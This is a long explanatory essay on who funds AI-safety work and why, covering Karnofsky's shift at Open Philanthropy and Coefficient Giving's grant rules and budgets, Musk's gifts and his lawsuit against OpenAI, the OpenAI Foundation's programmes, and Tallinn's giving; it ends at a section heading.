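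Karnofsky had given a statistical reason for his caution on GiveWell's blog in 2011. Suppose a donor thinks that charities achieve μ units of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Someone then produces an estimate *m* for one charity, with a likely error of *s*. If both follow a bell curve, the donor's best guess for that charity is

(μ/σ² + *m*/*s*²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/*s*²)

If μ and σ both equal 1, a charity with an estimate of 5 and an error of 1 gets a best guess of 3. A charity with an estimate of 1,000 and an error of 1,000 gets 1.001, because the donor learns almost nothing from such an unreliable estimate. The donor should therefore choose the first charity.

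The weak point is the bell curve, which practically rules out a charity hundreds of times better than average. If a few such charities exist, a very high estimate deserves more credit than it gets under the formula. Karnofsky later based much of his grantmaking on the belief that a few gifts achieve far more than the rest.

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money into a donor-advised fund and wait for something better. He believed that withholding money would push the institute to improve. Muehlhauser pointed out that the charity holding such a fund wouldn't be legally bound to follow the donor's wishes, and that reforming an existing organisation was probably easier than starting another. Karnofsky had refused only the institute, though, and in the same post he called reducing threats to human survival a promising cause and announced that GiveWell would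 investigate it.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he had gone from sceptic to advocate. A much longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, appeared with it. Most of the change came from asking why so few experts shared the institute's worries.

In 2012 he assumed that any important subject had a community of experts. He thought that if those experts ignored the institute, they probably had good arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to write down. He guessed that they had in mind something like the distinction between tools and agents.

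In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks of AI or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing them. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book beforehand and thought its message was very close to what the institute had been saying for years without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that matching an AI's goals to human values was a real problem. Karnofsky thought the critics' arguments were weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

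He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The experts had been silent because they had not considered the question, so he could infer little about the answer from their silence.

This was a fair test of his old theory, because he had made a prediction that failed. But the failure only removed an objection, since a lack of good counterarguments doesn't prove that advanced AI is dangerous, let alone that a donor can do anything about it.

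Developments in AI also influenced him. He had assumed that people would be able to inspect an AI's reasoning, and that tools would be easier to build than agents. But researchers were now making progress with *deep learning*, which produces systems whose workings are very hard to inspect, and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools.

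Karnofsky had also changed his view of how good ideas arise. In 2007 he had distrusted any plan that people couldn't try, measure and adjust. GiveWell's staff then examined 100 claimed successes from the history of philanthropy, and he found more successes than he had expected, many achieved by people who had simply reasoned well about a distant goal. He was struck by laboratories such as Bell Labs, which had produced major inventions without much competition or accountability, and by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had argued from simple premises for women's rights and the abolition of slavery. He recognised that historians remember successes better than failures, but he thought the successes were too frequent for that to explain them.

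Karnofsky also came to respect the effective altruists who had been arguing with him since 2007. He found that they seldom relied on tiny probabilities and usually claimed that the key scenarios were at least 1% or 10% likely. By 2016 he was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy. He admitted that his changing social circle had influenced him. He thought the effect was minor, but no one has a way to measure it.

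By early 2015 he believed the danger was real, but he wasn't sure it was still neglected, since whatever had persuaded him might have persuaded other donors. Elon Musk had just given money for AI-safety research. Open Philanthropy decided to add to Musk's program, commissioned a survey of the field, and in 2016 named AI an outstanding cause for philanthropy. It classified the work under global catastrophic risks, which include disasters that humanity would survive. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky had already said he preferred this category to existential risk.

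Moskovitz's change of mind mattered so much because very few people had to agree to a grant. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that in 2016 a staff member would investigate and recommend a grant, and Moskovitz and Tuna would approve it. Giving on Open Philanthropy's recommendation that year came to more than $100 million, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities, according to a talk transcribed by Open Philanthropy (2017).

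### Accepting many failures

Karnofsky described the first of his new rules, *hits-based giving*, in April 2016. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work "that is more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy was a "hits business", like publishing or venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for everything else. His examples included the heiress Katharine McCormick, who funded much of the research behind the contraceptive pill, and the Rockefeller Foundation, whose work on crops led to the Green Revolution.

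Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million. Ninety-five achieve nothing, and each of the other five does as much good as $40 million given to a reliable charity. Together they do as much good as $200 million, twice what the funder spent. If only one grant succeeds, the program does 40% as much good as giving the $100 million to the reliable charity. The strategy therefore depends on the success rate, which a funder learns slowly. If each grant has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 succeeds.

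In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), the effective altruist Peter Wildeford proposed a study of the real hit rate and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The rate would be harder to measure in AI safety, where a funder can't easily recognise a success, than in medicine or agriculture.

Karnofsky accepted that a funder who follows the rule must also sometimes bet against experts and conventional wisdom. Because a funder could use the rule to excuse almost any failure, he still insisted on investigating an idea thoroughly before betting on it. The rule has since become milder, and Coefficient Giving now says it has no built-in preference for risky or safe grants and expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted.

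### Splitting the money between moral outlooks

In December 2016, Karnofsky proposed *worldview diversification* as a rule for deciding how much should go to AI and how much to malaria, a question hits-based giving doesn't settle. He defined a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs, often impossible to prove, that favours one kind of giving. Some people care most about helping humans alive today, some give great weight to animals, and longtermists care most about the far future. Karnofsky suggested giving substantial sums to each worldview that seemed plausible, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest estimated value.

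Suppose a donor has $100 million and takes two outlooks seriously, one concerned with people alive today and the other with the far future. Returns fall as spending grows, because each outlook funds its best projects first. Let the good done rise with the square root of the money, so that four times the money does only twice the good. Suppose also that work for the future is ten times as valuable at every level of spending. If *x* million goes to people alive today, the total is

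√*x* + 10√(100 − *x*)

This is largest when *x* is about 0.99. A donor who trusts the common scale should therefore spend $99 million on the future and $1 million on the present. If the future's advantage is a thousandfold instead of tenfold, the donor should spend only about $100 on the present. Diminishing returns alone do not diversify giving much when one outlook implies astronomical benefits.

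Worldview diversification avoids this result by not using the common scale. The donor can instead compare each outlook's results to the most it could have achieved with the whole $100 million.

| To the present / to the future | Present, share of its best result | Future, share of its best result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million / $0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| $50 million / $50 million | 71% | 71% | 71% |
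| $1 million / $99 million | 10% | 99% | 55% |
| $0 / $100 million | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who finds the two outlooks equally convincing does best with an even split, but only if returns fall as funding grows. Otherwise, half the money would produce half the result, and every split would average 50%.

Convinced longtermists can reasonably ask why a donor should calculate the best split and then refuse to follow it. By their own figures, the even split does 23% less good than the best one, and the loss approaches 29% as the assumed advantage of funding the future grows. Karnofsky defended the even split because the calculation rests on beliefs a careful person might reject next year. If that happens, a donor who has funded several fields will already have knowledge and staff in each.

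Another objection is that nobody knows how to count outlooks. If the donor splits concern for people alive today into one outlook about health and another about income, and gives all three outlooks equal shares, the future's share drops from a half to a third, although nothing in the world has changed. Fixed shares can also waste money. In a year with a famine and few good AI projects, both causes might gain if one budget lent to the other, but a donor who sticks to the split would miss that chance.

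The rule suits very large donors best. Someone with $1,000 can't give either cause enough to reach diminishing returns, so giving a cause half the money produces about half the result.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. This was 60 times what it had given MIRI the year before. OpenAI's backers had already pledged up to $1 billion, so the laboratory did not lack funders. Open Philanthropy said it valued the partnership more than the research the grant would fund. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he could influence its approach to safety and governance.

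The announcement also disclosed that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The disclosure let outsiders judge the grant, but it couldn't make the advice independent, because some of the people best placed to advise Karnofsky on it worked at OpenAI. He had decided two years earlier that AI safety had no established experts. A funder who believes this will naturally turn to the few people who have thought hard about the subject, and in such a small field they were likely to be friends. A stricter rule would have kept Open Philanthropy away from much of the available knowledge.

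The grant gave a safety-minded funder a vote at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Nobody can say with confidence whether the grant succeeded, because we can't observe what OpenAI would have done without that vote.

### Where the money goes now

Karnofsky left in April 2024. Alexander Berger, who has led the organisation since 2023, joined to work on global public health and was sceptical of its interest in AI. According to TNW, he told Semafor, a news site, that the organisation's early bets on AI had aged well.

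Coefficient Giving says it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, through over 6,000 grants, and now runs 14 funds. Its plans for 2026 are close to the even split in the example above. It is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by Manifund, a charity that runs a platform for such grants. In July it announced $1 billion for the health charities that GiveWell recommends, up from the $175 million it had planned. These two sums would account for all of the roughly $2 billion that Berger expects to give, but Coefficient also funds other causes, such as farm animal welfare, so at least one of the figures must be approximate.

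Coefficient called the gift to GiveWell a one-off surge, so it may not mark a lasting policy of equal shares. It expects much more money in future, some of which depends on the value of volatile investments, including the couple's stake in the AI company Anthropic. It also conceded that the next dollar to GiveWell would do less good than in the past couple of years, an instance of the falling returns in the example.

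American causes get much less. According to TNW, Berger's reason is that the United States matters but is already comparatively well served. Coefficient's method for comparing health and well-being grants also favors poorer countries. It counts an extra dollar for someone earning $50,000 a year as one unit. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to income, an extra dollar for someone living on $500 a year counts as 100 units. A health program that does ten times as much good per dollar as giving that person cash scores 1,000. In 2026 Coefficient lowered the score it requires from about 2,000 to about 1,000. An American program can still qualify by changing a law that affects millions of people, and Coefficient has funded campaigns on housing and immigration, but a scholarship or a homeless shelter has little chance of qualifying.

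In 2025 its website listed programs for scientific research and economic growth, but none for the arts. Berger's argument about well-served causes would apply even more strongly to the arts, since Americans' gifts to arts and culture in 2025 were about 48 times what the main AI-safety funders gave worldwide.

### The other funders

Manifund compiled these estimates of giving to AI safety as of 1 November 2026. Many of them are guesses based on public statements.

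| Funder | Source of the money | 2025, $ million | 2026, expected, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
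| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | Various | 7 | 33 |

The figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, though both percentages are approximate. Its $1 billion for 2026 also covers dangers such as pandemics, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, but Coefficient's public database leaves out some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain because by November it had not published a list of its AI grants.

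Most of this growth comes from donors who already cared about the subject. The bulletin's compiler wrote in an earlier edition that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from people new to the cause. That is surprising, since almost everyone with a fortune must have seen the news about AI. They may worry about it but not know where to give, or they may assume that governments and AI companies will deal with the problem.

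The later figures change this picture only slightly. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026, but he had already co-founded his foundation for this work in 2023. The chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing for safety and security research, but this is a corporate contribution rather than the fortune of a newly persuaded individual. Jed McCaleb's foundation once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the funding did not seem to have materialised. There may be more new donors than the survey shows, because Longview and Astralis pool or advise on gifts from people they don't always name.

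### One couple's influence

Critics object that the field depends so heavily on one couple that they can decide what it studies. Researchers who need a grant have a reason to choose subjects that Coefficient's staff like, because they have few other places to go if it turns them down. The couple's history supports the worry. While Karnofsky misread the experts' silence, the couple did nothing for AI safety with their fortune, and when he changed his mind, the field's budget changed too. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller causes, including the welfare of digital minds, and groups that had relied on its money had to look for other funders.

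A related criticism, made by TNW, is that independent checks on AI increasingly depend on the value of AI shares, since the next wave of donors will be people who own them. If the shares fell, the budget for these checks would shrink. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and one of them, Redwood Research, had received a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November.

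Berger answers that somebody has to pay for this work, and the alternatives are worse. He told Semafor that governments move more slowly than philanthropy and that their AI institutes have struggled to keep staff. He said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He sees philanthropy as filling the gap until regulators are ready. This is a good reason for the couple to give, but it doesn't explain why one organisation should choose so many of the recipients.

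Coefficient has taken some steps to reduce the problem. It is looking for other donors who give more than $250,000 a year. When it invests in private companies that work on AI or biosecurity, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it won't profit from the policies it pays people to promote.

Moskovitz has also begun to give through funds whose advisers don't work for Coefficient. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, which relies on part-time evaluators. According to Manifund, the evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky warned donors against in 2012.

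## Elon Musk, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation

In January 2015 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million for research grants in AI safety. At the end of that year he helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit that aimed to build advanced AI, and he eventually gave it about $38 million. OpenAI has since become one of the world's most valuable companies. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and owns about a quarter of it. Musk thinks OpenAI betrayed the purpose of his gifts, but he lost his lawsuit in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue.

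### The 2015 grant competition

The $10 million went to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Musk had just attended its conference in Puerto Rico, which also settled Karnofsky's views on AI. According to CSER (2015), most of the money would pay for technical work on AI, and the rest would go to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. CSER is a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Musk was one of its advisers.

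The institute held an open competition for research projects by individuals and small teams and for new centres for policy and forecasting, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Max Tegmark (2015), the physicist who led the institute, announced in *And the winners are…* that experts had reviewed almost 300 proposals and recommended 37. The winners would share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this, so Musk gave about $5.8 million.

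The average grant was about $190,000. The largest, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, won $49,310, which Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected to pay for about a year of part-time research. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) described one project to teach machines to infer people's preferences from their body language, another to build a system that could explain its decisions, and a third on keeping intelligent weapons under human control. The program had about $11 million, including Open Philanthropy's money, so about $4 million remained after these grants. The institute awarded about $2 million more in a second competition in 2018.

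The program worked much like a government science grant, apart from its subject. Musk didn't have to judge the research, and many winners were university scientists whose colleagues could check their results. He therefore avoided the trouble Open Philanthropy had a year later in judging MIRI's mathematics. But academics on three-year grants had no say over what AI companies built.

### A billion dollars, mostly unpaid

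Musk worried especially about Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed him in May 2015 that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Thiel, who had used much the same argument against giving up dangerous technologies, was one of the backers OpenAI named at its launch in December 2015. The others included Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud-computing business. The founders promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

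They also announced that the backers had committed $1 billion. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless beside Google's spending, so he urged them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide.

OpenAI says it received about $130.5 million in donations, or 13% of the announced sum. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or 29% of the total. Open Philanthropy's $30 million, if OpenAI counted it, made up another 23%. The other backers' shares of the remaining $62 million or so are much less clear. Taken literally, Musk's offer would have cost him more than $900 million, though the founders had said from the start that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion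 in the first few years.

By 2017 they had concluded that donations would never be enough. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its budget. DeepMind's costs for the same year were about $442 million, more than three times everything OpenAI ever raised in gifts. The need for computing was also growing very fast. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers calculated that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In a year it would therefore grow by a factor of

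2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5

If prices stayed the same, a training run that cost $1 million would cost $11.5 million a year later and $133 million the year after that. Cheaper chips would offset only a little of this increase. Donors do sometimes give billions, as Griffin did with his $3 billion gift to Carnegie Mellon, but OpenAI would have needed a gift on that scale every year. In December 2018, Musk warned his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that they needed billions a year.

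According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in 2017 that the organization needed a company, but he wanted to own most of the company and run it. The other founders refused, and he left the board in 2018.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could sell investors a share of its future profits up to a limit. The earliest investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Employees could share in the profits too, which helped OpenAI compete with companies that paid their researchers partly in stock. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times all the gifts combined.

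The charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and in 2024 it received only $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, cautioned that tax forms can't show whether the company's product serves humanity.

### What the charity gained and gave up in 2025

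In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arm with a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It did so after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept control of the company and received about 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion.

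That is a thousand times what donors had given, and few charitable gifts can ever have grown so much. But the charity had given up its claim to everything above the investors' limits. Suppose the company eventually produces a total value of *V* for its owners, and the limits add up to *C*. In simplified form, the charity would have received *V* − *C* under the old rules, provided *V* was larger than *C*, and it receives 0.26*V* under the new ones. The old rules were better for the charity if

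*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > 1.35*C*

Suppose, for illustration, that the caps came to $1 trillion. If the company produced $1.2 trillion, the charity would have received $200 billion under the old rules and would get $312 billion under the new ones. If it produced $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion and would now get $2.6 trillion. The charity also has rights to further shares, which narrow the gap somewhat. But the founders had set the caps with an enormously valuable AI in mind, and the new structure costs the charity most in that case.

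### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, and Microsoft of helping them. He could point to OpenAI's founding papers, in which its organisers had stated that it did not exist for anyone's private gain. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up their gains, which Michigan Public (2026) put at up to $150 billion and SiliconANGLE (2026) at up to $180 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's own foundation.

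OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his money. One of them, Sarah Eddy, argued that he therefore "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". Normally a gift becomes the charity's property, and the donor can't direct its use afterwards. A donor who wants to bind the charity to a specific purpose needs to make that clear when giving, so much of the dispute was about what Musk and the other founders had understood in 2015.

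OpenAI also questioned Musk's motives. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In the same month he set up a rival company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI accused him of trying to hire away its staff for a competing business. After the trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", the Daily Journal reported.

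The jury in Oakland decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring his claims, so OpenAI could defeat them by showing that he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. It argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the limits on profit. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this point because the two sides disputed the facts.

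On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously sided with OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they did not need to consider Microsoft's role or Musk's own conduct. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

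Musk complained on X, his social network, that the verdict was based on when he sued, and he was right that it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. The verdict does weaken his claim that he was deceived, because the jury believed he had known enough to sue years earlier. But his complaint could still be fair despite being late, and the attorneys general, who were not bound by his deadline, had already settled for an arrangement that kept the charity in control.

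### What the OpenAI Foundation pays for

The foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was its stake in the company and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. It gave away $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets.

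A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out 5% a year, or more than $8 billion. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation is exempt from this rule because it still qualifies as a public charity. The foundation received its stake only in October 2025 and can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company, so one year of small grants doesn't prove that it is reluctant to give.

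In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. This would include the first part of $25 billion that it had promised, without a deadline, for curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. It has since announced these sums, several of which are minimums:

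| Program | Commitments, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects of AI | 250 | 35% |
| Life sciences: Alzheimer's disease | 100 | 14% |
| Life sciences: public health data | 125 | 18% |
| AI resilience | 130 | 18% |
| Community grants, 2025 and 2026 | 100 | 14% |

The list is incomplete. By December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, an article on the Chinese news site TMTPost.

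The health grants are the closest to conventional philanthropy. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that AI can analyse biological data very well but that many cures will require data nobody has collected. A single laboratory may have little reason to pay for a dataset that everyone else can use, so valuable datasets are never created. This reasoning applies Thiel's 2007 rule to medicine. One grant will test whether a nonprofit can acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private, and publish them so that other researchers can learn from the failures. Another will help the University of North Carolina collect data on hundreds of tumours for personalised cancer vaccines.

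The community grants are conventional too, apart from the foundation's interest in AI. The foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 local groups in December 2025 and $9.5 million more the following June. In October 2026 it announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide community services, support the arts or report local news. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says that these groups may use any company's AI, or none. The foundation reasons that people already trust local nonprofits and turn to them first when they need help.

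In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba give a reason for the $250 million on economic effects that is closer to the idea of transformative AI. They expect huge changes to the economy, are unsure how far or how fast these will go, and want to help design systems that keep people secure. This is much more ambitious than a job-training charity, but people would survive most of the harms in question.

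Work on catastrophic risk comes mainly under AI resilience, which Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads. It covers engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares these efforts to how societies learned to live with fire and electricity through building codes, fire departments and independent testing. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. He says the foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". AI companies already spend heavily on the safety of their models, so he wants to pay for outside evaluators and for research that the whole field can use.

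The resilience program makes up only 18% of the announced commitments, and that includes grants about children and teenagers, which clearly aren't work on catastrophic risks. Health and community grants make up 46%. By comparison, Coefficient Giving plans to spend about half of its 2026 money on catastrophic risks. But the foundation has recruited people from Coefficient's circle. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its health program, oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient, and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had assessed MIRI's mathematics, joined the board in September 2026.

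The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits doubt the foundation can be independent of the company. The foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently, but nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock. If a test it funded found a new model unsafe, and delaying the model's release lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.4 billion on the 2025 figures, more than ten times what it has announced for resilience. Its directors may well fund such tests, since the mission requires it, but no other large funder of AI safety has so much of its money in one AI company.

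### Companies instead of donations

Musk has long thought he could do more good through his companies than through gifts. In an April 2022 interview with TED's Chris Anderson, he argued that if philanthropy means love of humanity, Tesla, SpaceX and his brain-implant company Neuralink are philanthropic. He said Tesla speeds up the move to clean energy and SpaceX could let humanity survive a disaster on Earth by settling other planets. He also thought it was very hard to give money away for someone who cares about doing good rather than appearing to.

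Musk's argument has some merit. Tesla pushed other carmakers towards electric cars, which a charity could hardly have done with the same money. But customers pay for electric cars and satellite launches, whereas almost nobody pays for lower odds of extinction, so work on extinction risk needs charity under Thiel's rule. Musk himself funded such work through gifts in 2015. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his lawsuit, because if a company can serve humanity better than a charity, OpenAI's change of form was not in itself harmful. He would have to argue, as he did in court, that the wrong was taking money for one purpose and using it for another.

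Musk has relied little on charities, and his largest gift so far went to his own private foundation. In the autumn of 2021 the head of the United Nations World Food Programme asked him for $6 billion to fight famine. Musk said he would sell Tesla shares if the agency could show exactly how the money would solve world hunger, and the agency published a plan. That November he gave his foundation Tesla shares worth about $5.7 billion, a sum Vipers also reports in *Musk vows to give each U.S. child a SpaceX share*.

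Under the 5% rule, that gift alone obliged the Musk Foundation to spend about $285 million a year. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that the foundation had given away $237 million in the previous year, $421 million less than the law required. A foundation that doesn't make up such a shortfall in the following year owes a 30% tax on it. The Musk Foundation has funded a $100 million prize for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but also schools near Musk's companies' sites in Texas. It has not become a major funder of AI safety.

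In October 2026 Musk promised a much larger gift, unconnected to AI safety. On the day Anthropic announced a fund for public benefit, he recommended that the company give the shares "directly to the public". The next day he pledged one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America*, he presented this as a step towards "universal high income", his idea that AI and robots will produce enough for everybody. The economist Daron Acemoglu had challenged him to give away his fortune if he really believed that money would soon stop mattering.

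SpaceX then agreed to add a newly issued share for each child. Both shares will go into "Trump accounts", federal investment accounts for children. At the late-November price of $127.44, each child would get about $255, and 72 million children would get a total of about $18 billion, according to Broughton in *Elon Musk pledges to give away SpaceX shares to every American child*. Musk's half would be worth $9.2 billion, more than 900 times his 2015 grant program, but would take only about 1.1% of his 6.4 billion SpaceX shares. He will also bear nearly half the cost of the company's contribution, because new shares dilute every owner's stake and he holds 48.4%.

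Some critics suspect that Musk wants to reduce his taxes and to support the share price by giving stock to owners who can't sell it for years. A simpler objection is that his gift will go to rich and poor children alike, rather than to those who need help most. By contrast, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had pledged one share each to more than two million children in lower-income areas that July (The Western Journal, *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Distribute a Financial Gift*, 2026). Musk can't hand over his shares until June 2027, when SpaceX's post-IPO restrictions on selling them expire.

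## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Musk let experts pick the winners of his 2015 grant competition, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, delegates such decisions every year. Most of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recruits a panel of evaluators for each round and uses software to combine their opinions. Its rounds grew from $2 million in late 2019 to $35 million in 2025 and total about $146 million, according to figures in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Although Tallinn fears AI, he has also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies building it.

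### From Skype to existential risk

Tallinn wrote software for the file-sharing program Kazaa and then for Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for about $2.6 billion. In 2009 he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on smarter-than-human AI. He arranged to meet Yudkowsky and soon began donating to the Singularity Institute.

In the conversation that GiveWell published in 2011, Tallinn tried to persuade Holden Karnofsky that the institute deserved support. Karnofsky replied with an early version of his argument for tools over agents and proposed a "Google Maps" kind of AGI, which would only answer questions. Tallinn first thought he meant a limited system that couldn't, for instance, write programs. Karnofsky corrected him, and Tallinn agreed to discuss a machine that outdid the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. They now agreed on how powerful the machine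 would be, but not on whether the institute's research would make it safer. Karnofsky published his critique of the institute a year later, and Tallinn continued to donate.

Tallinn also helped found two research centres. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price and told him that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought he was at least as likely to die from an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. They and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. In 2014 Tallinn, Max Tegmark and three others started the Future of Life Institute, which later distributed Musk's $10 million. The new centres gave nervous academics a more respectable place to discuss the same worries than the Singularity Institute, which had no famous university or eminent scientists behind it.

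Tallinn judges causes largely by whether they threaten humanity's survival. He told CNBC in 2020 that AI, synthetic biology and dangers nobody has thought of yet worried him most, and that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it ran out of control. Hospitals, museums and most aid to the poor rank low by that standard, however much good they do. He also doesn't favour his own country. He has said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco or worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there.

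### A pledge tied to the price of ether

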